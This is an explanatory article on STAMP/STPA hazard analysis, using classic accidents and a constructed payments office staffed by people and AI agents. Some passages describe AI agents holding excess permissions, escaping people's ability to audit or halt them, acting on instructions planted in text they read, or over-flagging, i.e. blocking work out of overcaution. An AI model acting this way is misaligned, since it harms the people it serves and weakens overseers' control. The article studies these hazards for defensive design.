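# STAMP and STPA: hazard analysis for organisations of people and AI agents

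## Accidents as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s to explain accidents in systems that mix machinery, software and people. In her account, accidents happen because the technical, human or institutional controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits. This can happen when a part breaks, but also when every part works as designed. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry now widely use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis based on the model. STAMP describes a person, a program and a government agency in the same terms, so it may suit organisations in which staff and AI agents (AI models that use tools and take a series of actions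 towards a task) direct one another.

### Chains of failures

Safety engineers have long explained an accident as a chain of events, each directly caused by the one before. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, give the example of a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the operating pressure bursts the tank and throws fragments at anyone nearby. On this view, engineers prevent accidents by breaking the chain somewhere, for example with a thicker wall or a barrier between the tank and the workers.

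Two techniques apply this idea. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the loss and works backwards, joining possible causes with ANDs and ORs until each branch ends in the failure of a single part. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from the parts, lists the ways each can fail and traces the consequences upwards through the system. The results of either can be used to calculate the probability of a loss. Suppose a tank bursts only if its relief valve sticks (once in 1,000 demands) and its alarm is dead at the time (once in 100). Multiplying the two probabilities gives one burst in 100,000 demands.

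The multiplication is correct only if the valve and the alarm fail independently. According to Leveson and Thomas, the whole approach assumes that parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, do not feed back on one another, and interact in ways that an analyst can study pair by pair. They accept that the electromechanical systems of earlier decades came close enough to meeting these assumptions. One of their counterexamples is a lithium-ion aircraft battery. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft's system for clearing smoke was not independent of the fault, because its valves needed power and the malfunction also shut down the unit that supplied it.

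Software fits the approach even less well, because a program does not wear out at a rate that statistics can capture, as corroding metal does. It carries out its instructions every time, and it does harm when those instructions are wrong for the situation. The analyst also has to choose where a chain of events begins. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) argues that the choice of events is largely subjective, except for the physical events just before the loss. After the gas release at Bhopal, Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. Leveson considers the maintenance worker a minor figure, because a long series of separate decisions had already left the plant in a state where any slight error would set off a disaster.

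### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. According to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, a description of the plan by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the spacecraft was to descend by parachute and then on its engines, which would stop once sensors in the footpads detected the ground. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explained that thrust lasting more than 50 milliseconds after contact could overturn the lander, so the software was designed to stop the engines when the first of the three legs touched down.

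In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000) reported what the JPL review board he chaired thought had gone wrong. When the legs unfolded, while the lander still hung from its parachute, the touchdown sensors produced a brief false signal. The software recorded a touchdown if a signal lasted for two consecutive readings. Ground tests showed that most of the false signals lasted that long, and with three legs it was almost certain that at least one would. The touchdown logic came on at an altitude of 40 metres and, with a touchdown already recorded, would have cut the engines at once. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at roughly 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second (√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40)), which matches Casani's figure. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

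Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no data during the descent. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the JPL Special Review Board had little doubt about the probable cause but conceded that it could not rule out others.

Leveson lists the loss of Mars Polar Lander among accidents in which every component operated as specified. The engines would have shut down on command, and the JPL Special Review Board judged that the touchdown sensor, though sensitive to noise, "should have worked as expected" electrically. Casani, however, said that the engineers had meant the software to ignore signals from before the 40-metre mark, and that this "was not properly implemented". NASA's lessons-learned entry *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) helps to reconcile the two accounts. Neither the written software requirements nor the test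 plans called for a check that the program could withstand such brief signals, so it may well have met its specification without doing what its designers intended. Whether that makes it a failed component depends on how failure is defined. A backup would not have helped, because a second copy of the same program would have shut down the engines at the same moment.

Any one leg could stop the engines, so that a second sensor could do the job if the first one failed. This precaution also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could stop them. Leveson warned that redundancy, the standard protection against failing parts, can in this way make accidents caused by interactions between parts more likely. She calls these system accidents, a term she takes from Charles Perrow, and contrasts them with component failure accidents.

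JPL had drawn a fault tree for the landing, which complicates the use of the lander as an argument against fault trees. After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, the laboratory gathered over 50 senior specialists, who produced the tree and listed a premature touchdown signal among the dangers. The JPL Special Review Board found that Lockheed Martin, the contractor, then gave them a description of the software that left them with no concerns. The software did not behave as described. The fault tree had identified the danger, but the danger remained because one organisation misunderstood another's work, and a fault tree of a spacecraft has no obvious branch for such a misunderstanding.

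Leveson and Thomas describe a less disputable example, a runway accident. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after it lands but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed show that the aircraft has landed. On a very wet runway, the wheels hydroplaned and these signs did not appear, so the software blocked the reversers, as it was designed to. The pilots could not engage them, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

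### The control loop

The basic concept in STAMP is the constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy, whereas in older models it is the event. Leveson suggests that the constraint for the lander might be that the descent engines stay on until it reaches the surface. Something has to enforce this constraint, and STAMP represents the enforcement as a loop.

The controlled process, here the lander's powered descent, is at the bottom of the loop. A controller, in this case the flight software, directs the process by issuing control actions such as the command to cut thrust. Sensors in the legs send feedback to the controller, which uses it to build a process model, its picture of the state of the process and anything else relevant to the decision. In a program, this model is just a set of stored variables. One of the lander's variables recorded whether it had touched down. The control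 algorithm is the rule for choosing an action given the process model. In this case, the rule was to cut the engines if the lander was below 40 metres and a touchdown had been recorded.

The loop probably ran as follows on the day. When the legs unfolded, false feedback changed the software's process model to "landed", and nothing afterwards corrected it. At 40 metres the software correctly applied its rule to this false premise and commanded the engines to stop. They did, and the lander violated its constraint.

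STAMP relies heavily on the controller's process model to explain accidents. Leveson draws on Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that any controller must contain a model of a process to control it effectively. The model may need only one or two variables, as for a thermostat, or a great many, as for air traffic control. Engineers usually call a human controller's process model a mental model, and the control algorithm may be an operating procedure or a rule of thumb. The model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a flaw in the code, or become wrong later because feedback is false, late or absent.

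Leveson and Thomas give an everyday example of missing feedback. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, though the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, as a car's does, but the simulator did not show the dip, so the pilots kept braking, longer and harder than they needed to. The remedy was to change the software, whereas someone looking for a faulty component might have bought stronger pedals or punished the pilots.

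Accidents can also start elsewhere in the control loop. A command may not reach the process it was meant for, or the process may be unable to carry it out. An accident can then happen even if the controller's beliefs and commands are correct.

### From one loop to a hierarchy

A controller in one loop is usually the controlled process in another. An aircraft's automation sends commands to the physical systems and takes commands from the flight crew, who take instructions from air traffic control. The hierarchy continues from the people at the controls up to their managers, the company, and then regulators and legislators. Each level sets limits for the level below and relies on reports from it. Leveson's 2026 paper describes the loop in ordinary management terms: the controller has responsibilities, its control actions are its authority, and the feedback provides at least part of its accountability.

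Her main example there is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Shell was restarting the plant after a brief stop to replace catalyst pellets in a reactor. The operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the new pellets and gave off gas. A protection system then closed the route to the flare, which burns off exhaust gas, to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, the reactor exploded, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite. None of the physical safety equipment had failed before the vessels burst.

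The operators had raised the heat when it was already too high. They had no training in start-ups, Shell had configured the automation for normal running, so it gave them almost no help, and no instrument showed how fast the temperature was climbing. They thought the reactor was slow to start and the alarms were normal for a start-up. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, although the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations. Management had let operators without the necessary experience write the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Dutch regulators, short of resources, confirmed at annual inspections that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot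 checks of their use.

An investigator who stopped at the operators would have blamed them and missed most of this. People at several levels had the false belief about the catalyst in their process models, and tests or incident reports that reached them could have corrected it. The lander accident also involved a wrong process model at a higher level of control. JPL's specialists formed it from Lockheed Martin's description of its software, which was a form of feedback.

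Inspecting the parts one at a time therefore cannot establish safety. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, one that arises only as the parts interact within an environment. If a plant must keep valve A open whenever valve B is closed, examining either valve alone won't show whether it does. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state whose cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device and the local car ferries both worked as intended, but the ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them. The ferry system then stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. Maintaining an emergent property requires a controller with authority over the interactions. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft apart when airlines left to themselves might all choose to land at five in the afternoon.

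Control in this sense includes spare parts, interlocks, maintenance, insurance, the law and a firm's culture. Almost any accident then counts as a failure of control, and Leveson and Thomas treat the chain of failures as a special case within STAMP. This breadth makes the central claim hard to refute. The claim works better as guidance on where to look, and its usefulness depends on what people find there. Leveson also redefines risk as how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than how probable and severe the failures are. An engineer who must give a regulator a single probability can't get one from this definition.

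### The model and its two methods

Leveson developed STAMP after trying to repair the older chain-of-events model. In 1995 she proposed adding two layers of explanation above the chain, one for the conditions that allowed the events and another for the organisational and social weaknesses behind those conditions. She tried the scheme on eight aerospace accidents and concluded that it improved on a chain alone but gave little help in deciding which events and conditions to include. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2003), she proposed STAMP instead. The 2004 paper added an early form of STPA and applied it to an airborne collision-avoidance system and to Ontario's public water supply. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) set out the theory at length, and the 2018 handbook turned STPA into a procedure for beginners.

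STAMP itself is a theory of causes, which Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, boils down to the proposition that inadequate control causes accidents. Nobody can "do" STAMP to a system. For that there are two methods. Investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after an accident, to find out which controls were inadequate and why. Analysts use STPA beforehand, ideally while the design is still on paper, to find the controls that could prove inadequate. Leveson and Thomas claim that it finds more than the older methods do, though Leveson conceded in 2026 that very few of the comparisons, at least with one leading rival, are scientific. STPA has four steps:

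1. The analysts establish which losses the stakeholders want to prevent, where the system ends, and which states of the system, the hazards, could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers with their control actions and feedback.
3. They go through the control actions and ask in what circumstances each would be unsafe, whether because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
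4. They work out why a controller would act in that way, and why a safe command might have no effect.

The diagram is especially useful where AI agents work among people, because scales of automation don't describe such arrangements well. These scales, such as the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, rate how much of a task a machine takes over from a person. They presuppose an operator, a machine and a task to divide between them. Suppose an office uses two AI agents to pay suppliers' invoices. One checks the invoices and passes work to the other, which prepares the payments. A clerk approves payments and can send work back to either agent, and a manager sets the rules for all of them. Rating each agent as highly automated would not show whether the checking agent may give the other one orders, whose instruction prevails if the checking agent and the clerk disagree, or who finds out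 when a payment goes wrong. A control structure records who may command whom and what information comes back. Its vertical axis stands for authority, as Leveson and Thomas define it, with commands running down and feedback running up, and controllers that only exchange information can sit side by side. An agent's place in the diagram doesn't depend on its intelligence. An arrow from the clerk to an agent means that the clerk has a way to send it instructions, but the agent may not follow them.

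## Setting the boundary, the losses and the hazards

In the first step of STPA, the analysts define the losses, the system boundary and the hazards, and then turn each hazard into a constraint. The later steps all refer back to these lists, so the analysts can easily overlook an outcome that is missing from them.

### A constructed example

The following supplier-payments office is constructed, and larger than the one sketched above. It pays 600 invoices over a ten-hour day, in 40 batches of 15 that leave every 15 minutes. Three people and four AI agents run it:

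- The head of finance sets policy.
- A planning agent assigns the work.
- A records agent keeps the suppliers' details and can change their bank details.
- A payments agent releases the batches.
- A checking agent looks for irregularities and raises alerts.
- Two human approvers phone suppliers to confirm changed bank details, and can freeze payments.

The office has to guard against an old fraud in which someone poses as a supplier and asks for future payments to go to a new account.

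### From stakeholders to losses

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each values, and restating each value as a loss. For example, if an operator values a usable fleet of aircraft, the corresponding loss is "loss of aircraft". Losses can also involve a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. The description of a loss should not mention a component or a cause, because "deaths from brake failure" would assume what goes wrong before the analysts had investigated it. The analysts should also write down any losses they leave out.

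In the constructed office, the company values its money and the suppliers value being paid on time. This gives two losses:

- **L-1:** The company loses money.
- **L-2:** Late payment harms suppliers.

The example leaves out leaks of suppliers' bank details, to keep the analysis small. A real office would probably want to include them.

Analysts can easily forget the people whom an overcautious system would hurt. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, imagine an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any bombing they may be planning. They list a single loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. If that is the only loss, an agent that flagged every conversation would look safe as long as the human officers could keep up with it. The people it wrongly flagged also have a stake, and one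 of the paper's later tables does mention people affected by false alarms. STPA allows analysts to add losses later, but by then they may have done much of the analysis without considering these people. In the payments office, L-2 guards against this mistake, because without it an office that never paid anyone would pass the analysis.

### Where the system ends

The analyst chooses the boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around the parts that the designers have some control over. For example, whether a radioactive release from a nuclear plant kills anyone may depend on the wind and on how near the closest town is. The plant's engineers can't change the wind and may have no say over where the town is, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are a loss even though they would happen outside the boundary.

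The head of finance, the four agents, the two approvers and the supplier records are inside the boundary of the constructed office. Suppliers, fraudsters and the bank are outside it. The firm that trained the agents' AI models is also outside, because the office can switch models or restrict what an agent may do, but can't retrain a model.

Even a small system can produce a long analysis, so *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, advises beginners to narrow the boundary further, for example by leaving maintenance and restarts for a separate analysis. It also advises them to consult people who know the system and to record their decisions. Berger's example covers one driverless machine carrying goods around an industrial site in daylight, and ignores the effects of Nordic weather. The assumed stopping distance of about 15 metres is for dry asphalt, so the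 results may not hold on ice.

Berger also has analysts list the system's operating conditions before they name any losses, because some dangers arise only when several conditions coincide. The handbook leaves this task until later. For the payments office, the list might include the rush at the end of the month and days when one approver is away.

### The company's losses or society's

When the system is an AI company, the people at risk may include many outsiders. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a generic company whose AI agents work on its own software. They draw the boundary around the company and list six losses from the company's point of view: its intellectual property, its ethical and safety standards, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its internal infrastructure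 and code. They treat deaths, or humanity losing control of critical infrastructure, as losses to society, a stakeholder one level above the company. If someone stole the company's technology, for example, the company would lose intellectual property, and the technology might spread uncontrolled through society.

Carlucci and colleagues concede that this "appears to understate the stakes", but argue that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

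This is a good reason for keeping the hazards inside the company, but a weaker one for leaving society's losses off the list. Leveson and Thomas separate losses from hazards largely so that a loss can occur outside the designers' control. The analysts could have kept the company as the system and added "people outside the company die or are injured" as a seventh loss. On the current list, harm to outsiders counts only if it also damages something the company values, such as its reputation or legal standing. Harm that nobody traced to the company, and that broke no law or company policy, might not count. The constructed office's list is slightly broader, since L-2 falls on suppliers, who are outside the boundary.

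### Hazards as states of the system

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from everyone. The state must also be one that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, although it could lead to a crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

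Leveson and Thomas give a formula for the wording: the system, then the unsafe condition, then the losses it can lead to, in brackets. For the constructed office this gives:

- **H-1:** The office pays an unconfirmed account [L-1, L-2].
- **H-2:** The office withholds a payment that is due [L-2].

An account is confirmed once the supplier itself has verified the bank details now on file. H-1 is a hazard rather than a loss because the new details may be genuine, and the money would then reach the supplier. In the worst case, a fraudster sent them, and the company loses its money while the real supplier goes unpaid.

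First drafts of hazards tend to go wrong in a few ways, which the constructed office can illustrate:

| Draft | What is wrong with it | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| An approver is too busy to phone the supplier | It names a cause | The office pays an unconfirmed account |
| The payments agent crashes | It names the failure of a component | The office withholds a payment that is due |
| A fraudster poses as a supplier | It describes something outside the boundary | The office pays an unconfirmed account |
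| The office makes an unsafe payment | It leaves "unsafe" undefined | The office pays an unconfirmed account |
| The office owes suppliers money | It describes the normal state of the office | The office withholds a payment that is due |

The first two mistakes are the most harmful because they narrow the search too early. A team that wrote down the busy approver would look for ways to reduce the approvers' workload, and might never ask whether the records agent could change an account after the phone call. Engineers trained in the older methods often start from failures or departures from the specification, and so assume that the specification is safe.

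Published analyses don't always follow these rules. Barrett and colleagues' hazard for the intelligence agency is an "unidentified bombing threat", which combines a plot outside the agency with the agency's failure to notice it. "The monitoring system does not flag a planned bombing" would cover only the part the agency can change. Berger lets "the system" in the formula mean any element of the system, whereas Leveson and Thomas insist that it mean the whole system.

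They also recommend combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because a long list is hard to review and its gaps are hard to spot. In a large analysis, the team can later split a hazard by asking what has to be controlled to prevent it. For example, keeping an aircraft on the ground clear of other objects requires controlling its braking, acceleration and steering. Leveson and Thomas derive ten sub-hazards from these three, such as braking too weakly after landing. The payments office analysis doesn't need sub-hazards.

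### Loss of control over an AI

Losing control of advanced AI is a common fear among people who worry about the technology, and Barrett and colleagues report two views on whether to list it as a loss or a hazard. They attribute the first to Francesca Gomez, who regards loss of control as a psychological harm in itself, alongside death or financial loss, to be prevented whatever else follows. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state, because someone whose well-being depends on a system that people no longer control is in danger but has not yet come to harm.

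Barrett and colleagues note that "loss of control" has a broader meaning in STAMP, where it covers any breach of the safety constraints. By that standard, the payments office loses control each time it pays an unconfirmed account, even if every agent followed its instructions.

Carlucci and colleagues count loss of control over the company's infrastructure and code as a loss, but they define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. That reads more like the definition of a hazard, because the state is serious due to the harm that may follow.

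Including loss of control in the list of losses makes little difference to which hazards appear in their analysis. Seven of their eight hazards can lead to it, but each of the seven can also lead to at least two of the other five losses. Taking it off the list would not remove any hazards, though it could change the order in which the company dealt with them, because analysts can rank their results by the losses involved.

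Whether loss of control is classed as a loss or a hazard matters more when the analysts foresee no other loss. If it is a loss, a company must prevent it even when its agents are running everything well. If it is a hazard, the analysts must name a loss that would follow from it, or they have no grounds for keeping it on the list of hazards.

In the constructed office, the stakeholders said they valued money and prompt payment, so an agent that nobody can stop is a possible cause of H-1 or H-2 rather than a loss or hazard itself. If the company also valued its staff's ability to overrule the agents as an end in itself, it could add the loss of that ability as a third loss.

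### From hazards to constraints

To get a constraint, the analysts turn the hazard round and state the condition that the system must keep to. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind for when the hazard arises anyway. Aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and if two of them come closer than that, something must detect it and prevent a collision. The constructed office has four constraints:

| Hazard | To prevent it | If it happens anyway |
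|---|---|---|
| H-1: The office pays an unconfirmed account | **SC-1:** The office must pay only confirmed accounts | **SC-3:** If the office pays an unconfirmed account, it must detect this and act to limit the loss |
| H-2: The office withholds a payment that is due | **SC-2:** The office must make every payment when it is due | **SC-4:** If the office withholds a due payment, it must detect this and act to limit the harm to the supplier |

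Carlucci and colleagues add an informal third kind of constraint, for after a loss has occurred. One of their hazards is an AI system with more permissions than its task requires. The company must restrict the system's permissions to what the task requires. If the system still has excess permissions, the company must revoke them before the system can use them. If the system has already used them and caused losses, the company must undo the changes, including any accounts it created.

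A constraint should leave the solution open. The approvers currently confirm accounts by phone, but SC-1 doesn't mention phone calls because the office may find a better way. The analysts can also fill in numbers later. One of the handbook's constraints requires an aircraft to start braking within "TBD" seconds of landing.

The constraint must still be definite enough for the analysts to tell when the system has broken it. One of Berger's hazards is that the machine moves when people are nearby. The strict inverse, that it must not move when people are nearby, could keep it at a standstill for much of the day on a site full of workers. Berger writes instead that its movement "shall not cause safety risk to people nearby", which leaves open what counts as a risk. Later, more specific constraints, such as stopping when someone is on a crossing, partly define this.

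The payments office has a similar difficulty because its constraints conflict. The surest way to satisfy SC-1 is to pay nobody, which violates SC-2. If an approver freezes payments for an hour, four batches containing 60 invoices don't go out. The timetable has no spare batches, so 60 invoices remain unpaid at the end of the day unless the office enlarges the later batches or works past its normal hours. Some of those invoices may have been due.

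## Drawing the control structure of people and AI agents

The constraints on the payments office specify what the office as a whole must do, but not which person or agent must do it. In the second step of STPA, the analysts divide this work among the controllers and draw the commands and feedback each one needs.

### From constraints to feedback

Leveson and Thomas demonstrate the procedure on an aircraft's wheel brakes, where one constraint is that the aircraft must slow down soon enough after landing. They first choose the controllers, which are the flight crew and a computer that can apply the brakes by itself. They then give each controller responsibilities that together must satisfy the constraint. The computer must brake automatically on landing and pulse the brakes in a skid. The crew decide when to brake, and take over if the computer malfunctions.

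The rest of the diagram follows from the responsibilities. The crew need a control action that disables the computer so that they can take over. To know when to use it, they need a process model that includes whether the computer is working, and feedback about its faults to keep that model accurate. The computer needs the wheel speeds so that it can detect a skid and pulse the brakes. An analyst who started from the existing sensors instead would list the feedback that the designers had already thought of, and could miss other feedback that the responsibilities require.

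McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, offer questions for breaking a task down further. For each function, the analysts ask what information the operator needs and where it comes from, what actions result and who receives them, and what else could influence those actions. They then label each answer as feedback, a control action, a controlled process, or another input or output. In one example, a car picks its own route using other drivers' reports, and the answers to the last question include instructions from an unauthorised source. AI agents have the same weakness, since they may act on any text they read, including text that nobody meant as an instruction.

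The first diagram should be coarse. Leveson and Thomas treat two or three pilots as one flight crew and begin with broad commands such as a climb, leaving the individual levers for later. For machine-learning systems, *From Silos to Systems* (2024) recommends starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions. A first sketch of the hypothetical payments office could have three boxes: the head of finance, the staff and agents, and the payments. This sketch is detailed enough to ask how the head of finance would hear about a wrong payment, but not to work out which agent should have stopped it.

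### The control structure of the payments office

Splitting the middle box gives the structure below, which is also constructed. The processes at the bottom are the supplier records and the payments.

| Controller | Responsibilities | Control actions | Feedback and other inputs | What it must have right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of finance | Set rules that keep payments safe and prompt [SC-1 to SC-4] | Set policy for the approvers and the planning agent | Daily report from the planning agent; approvers' reports of freezes | Whether the rules work and the office follows them |
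| Approvers (two) | Confirm changed accounts [SC-1]; limit the harm from wrong or missing payments [SC-3, SC-4] | Confirm or reject an account; freeze payments; lift a freeze | Notices of changed accounts from the records agent; suppliers' answers by phone; alerts from the checking agent | Which accounts are unconfirmed; whether a freeze is on and still necessary |
| Planning agent | Get every due invoice into a batch on time [SC-2] | Assign work to the other three agents | Progress reports from those agents | Which invoices are due; what each agent has finished |
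| Records agent | Keep suppliers' details correct [SC-1] | Change a supplier's bank details | Suppliers' requests; the stored records | Which requests are genuine; which details are current |
| Payments agent | Release each batch on time [SC-2], to confirmed accounts only [SC-1] | Release a batch | Approvers' decisions on accounts; the bank's receipts | Which invoices are due; which accounts are confirmed; whether a freeze is on |
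| Checking agent | Spot wrong or missing payments [SC-3, SC-4] | None | Supplier records; released batches; the list of due invoices | What a normal payment or change looks like |

The head of finance is at the top of the diagram. The approvers and the planning agent are side by side on the next level because neither commands the other, and the other three agents are below them. The planning agent commands the payments agent by telling it which invoices to pay, and the approvers command it by telling it which accounts are confirmed and when to stop.

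The approvers cannot bypass the payments agent, because a freeze is a command to that agent. Leveson and Thomas describe pilots who normally brake through the automation but can bypass it in an emergency. The equivalent here would be an arrow directly from the approvers to the payments, representing, for example, a way to block payments at the bank.

### Commands, reporting lines and data

An organisation chart of the same office would probably show three people and no agents. It would also leave out control between organisations. Air traffic controllers direct pilots whom they don't employ, and a control structure includes that relationship because the controllers have authority over the use of the airspace.

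A data flow diagram has the opposite fault. It includes too much and doesn't separate commands from other traffic. A command can make a valve open, but a high temperature reading can also make a controller turn on a fan, so triggering a response doesn't make a message a command. Leveson and Thomas identify a command by the purposeful decision behind it, made in pursuit of a goal, usually by someone who supervises the recipient and has wider responsibilities. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the declaration is still feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control.

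By this test, the checking agent's alerts are feedback too. The approvers ought to respond to them, but the checking agent can't order a freeze. Although it is an AI agent, it serves as a sensor in the approvers' control loop, so the table gives it no control actions.

The arrows also leave out how a message travels. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio and a satellite, but one arrow is enough at this stage. Its label should give the content of the command, such as "freeze payments" rather than "chat message", so that the office could replace its chat system without redrawing the diagram. The channel still matters for safety, for instance if outsiders can write to it, but analysts can add such details in the fourth step, when they look for causes.

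### Checking the structure

Analysts can check much of the structure by reading across the table. Each responsibility should have the control actions it requires, and each action should have the feedback its controller needs to choose it well. Leveson and Thomas also advise looking for conflicts and gaps between responsibilities, and for physical processes that nobody controls. They don't require a feedback arrow beside every command, because a controller may act on one process and watch the effect on another.

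The checking agent's row lists a responsibility but no action. This may be acceptable because the approvers can act on the agent's alerts, but two of the office's constraints then depend on how quickly they do so.

The payments agent's row has a more serious gap. This agent must know which accounts are confirmed, and it learns this from the approvers. It keeps a list of the suppliers whose accounts they have confirmed, but takes the account number from the supplier's record when it releases a batch. If the records agent changes that number, the approvers get a notice, but the payments agent does not. Suppose the change happens at 10:05 and the next batch leaves at 10:15, before an approver has phoned the supplier. The supplier is still on the list, so the payments agent pays the new account, which nobody has confirmed. This is hazard H-1, even though both agents did what the office asked.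 The missing feedback path would run from the supplier records to the payments agent and report each change.

The same check works on a larger scale, for example on the generic AI company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed.

### The places an AI can occupy

Barrett and colleagues sketch several arrangements of people and AI. In the simplest, a person controls an AI directly, or controls a larger process that contains one. In another, the person commands an automated controller, which may be an AI, and the controller directs the process. An AI can also assist a human controller who still issues the commands. These control loops can be stacked, with managers, executives and regulators above the people who deal with the AI, or they can sit side by side and interact. The paper also sketches separate loops for the phases of an AI's life, such as development and operation, and loops that a hostile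 person or agent undermines.

The payments office combines several of these arrangements. The planning agent is an automated controller, and the checking agent is an aid to the approvers. The payments agent controls the payments, but it is also part of what the approvers and the planning agent control.

Of the arrangements they described, Barrett and colleagues analysed only the simplest, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and only while the system is in operation. They left out AI controllers, AI aids, management and regulatory layers, malicious people, and interactions among several agents, whether inside the process or across separate systems. Their catalogue of causes could therefore help with an approver's control of the payments agent, but it wasn't designed for the planning agent's control of the same agent or for exchanges between the records agent and the checking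 agent.

Analysts must also decide whether an agent is one controller or several. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The controllers it identifies include the language model, a layer that validates the output, a gate that controls whether reports can be exported, and an engineer on call. One hazard it finds is that the software emails a report while validation errors remain unresolved. An analyst who drew the whole tool as a single box called "AI" could miss this hazard, because the fault lies in the software around the model.

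The payments agent likewise consists of a model and the program that runs it. If a freeze is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it. The model's compliance matters much less if the program cuts off access to the bank during a freeze. The analysts can draw the agent as one box in a first diagram, but they should split it into model and program once they need to know which part enforces the freeze.

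### Commands and information between agents

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) argue in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* that STAMP had not fully defined the more complex interactions found in teams. They list nine for analysts to show in a control structure, including shared authority, transfers of authority, and changes in who belongs to the team. They sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found more of these features in systems not yet in service than in those already flying, though they warn that the sample isn't representative. In their generic diagram of a team, each controller needs a model of its collaborators as well as of the process. The approvers, for example, need an accurate idea of what the checking agent tends to miss.

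Messages between agents are often hard to classify. If the planning agent tells the payments agent that an invoice is due today, the message could be information or an order to pay. Designers of conventional programs usually prevent this ambiguity by giving commands a fixed format. Language-model agents may send both kinds of message as ordinary sentences through one channel, so the recipient has to tell them apart.

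The analysts can decide whether a message should be treated as a command or as information by asking what authority the sender has. The planning agent may assign work, so putting an invoice in a batch is a command. It has no authority to confirm accounts, so if it writes that a supplier's account "has been checked", that is only information, and the payments agent should not treat it as a confirmation. If a message can be both a command and information, the diagram is clearer with a separate arrow for each.

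Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that confusing commands with feedback rarely changes the results much. If analysts label a command as feedback, they will skip it when they look for unsafe control actions, but they should find the same problem in the fourth step, when they ask what happens if feedback is missing or late. A team that runs out of time before that step would miss the problem.

### New agents and shared files

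An agent may create other agents during a task, so the diagram can be out of date within minutes. Suppose the planning agent could start a second payments agent during the month-end rush. The analysts would have to ask whether an approver's freeze also reaches the new agent, and who shuts that agent down.

If the new agents are copies with the same authority, one box can represent them all, with a limit on their number. The planning agent's control actions then include starting and stopping them, and it needs feedback on how many are running. If the new agents have different authority, a separate diagram for each configuration is safer, though a team that can change in many ways would need too many diagrams. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) addresses the related problem of software that reconfigures itself. In its method, analysts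 draw the structure, then identify and classify the changes the system can make to itself. They keep enough detail in the diagram to reason about how each change affects safety.

Shared memory and files are harder to notice because nobody may have intended them as a means of communication. Kopeikin and colleagues describe three cases in which controllers exchange information actively by sending messages, passively by one observing another, or not at all, so that a controller can only predict what the others will do. A shared file allows passive exchange. For example, the records agent might write in the notes field of a supplier's record that a new account looks fine, and the payments agent might mistake the note for an approver's confirmation.

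A control structure normally shows the channels that designers created on purpose, so analysts have to look for the others in the agents' permissions. They could draw an arrow from every agent that can write to a file to every other agent that can read it. If every agent can do both, four agents need 12 arrows and ten need 90. It is usually simpler to draw the file as a controlled process that each agent can change and monitor, so that ten agents need only 20 arrows. However, the diagram then no longer shows which agent is influencing which.

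### Shared and moving authority

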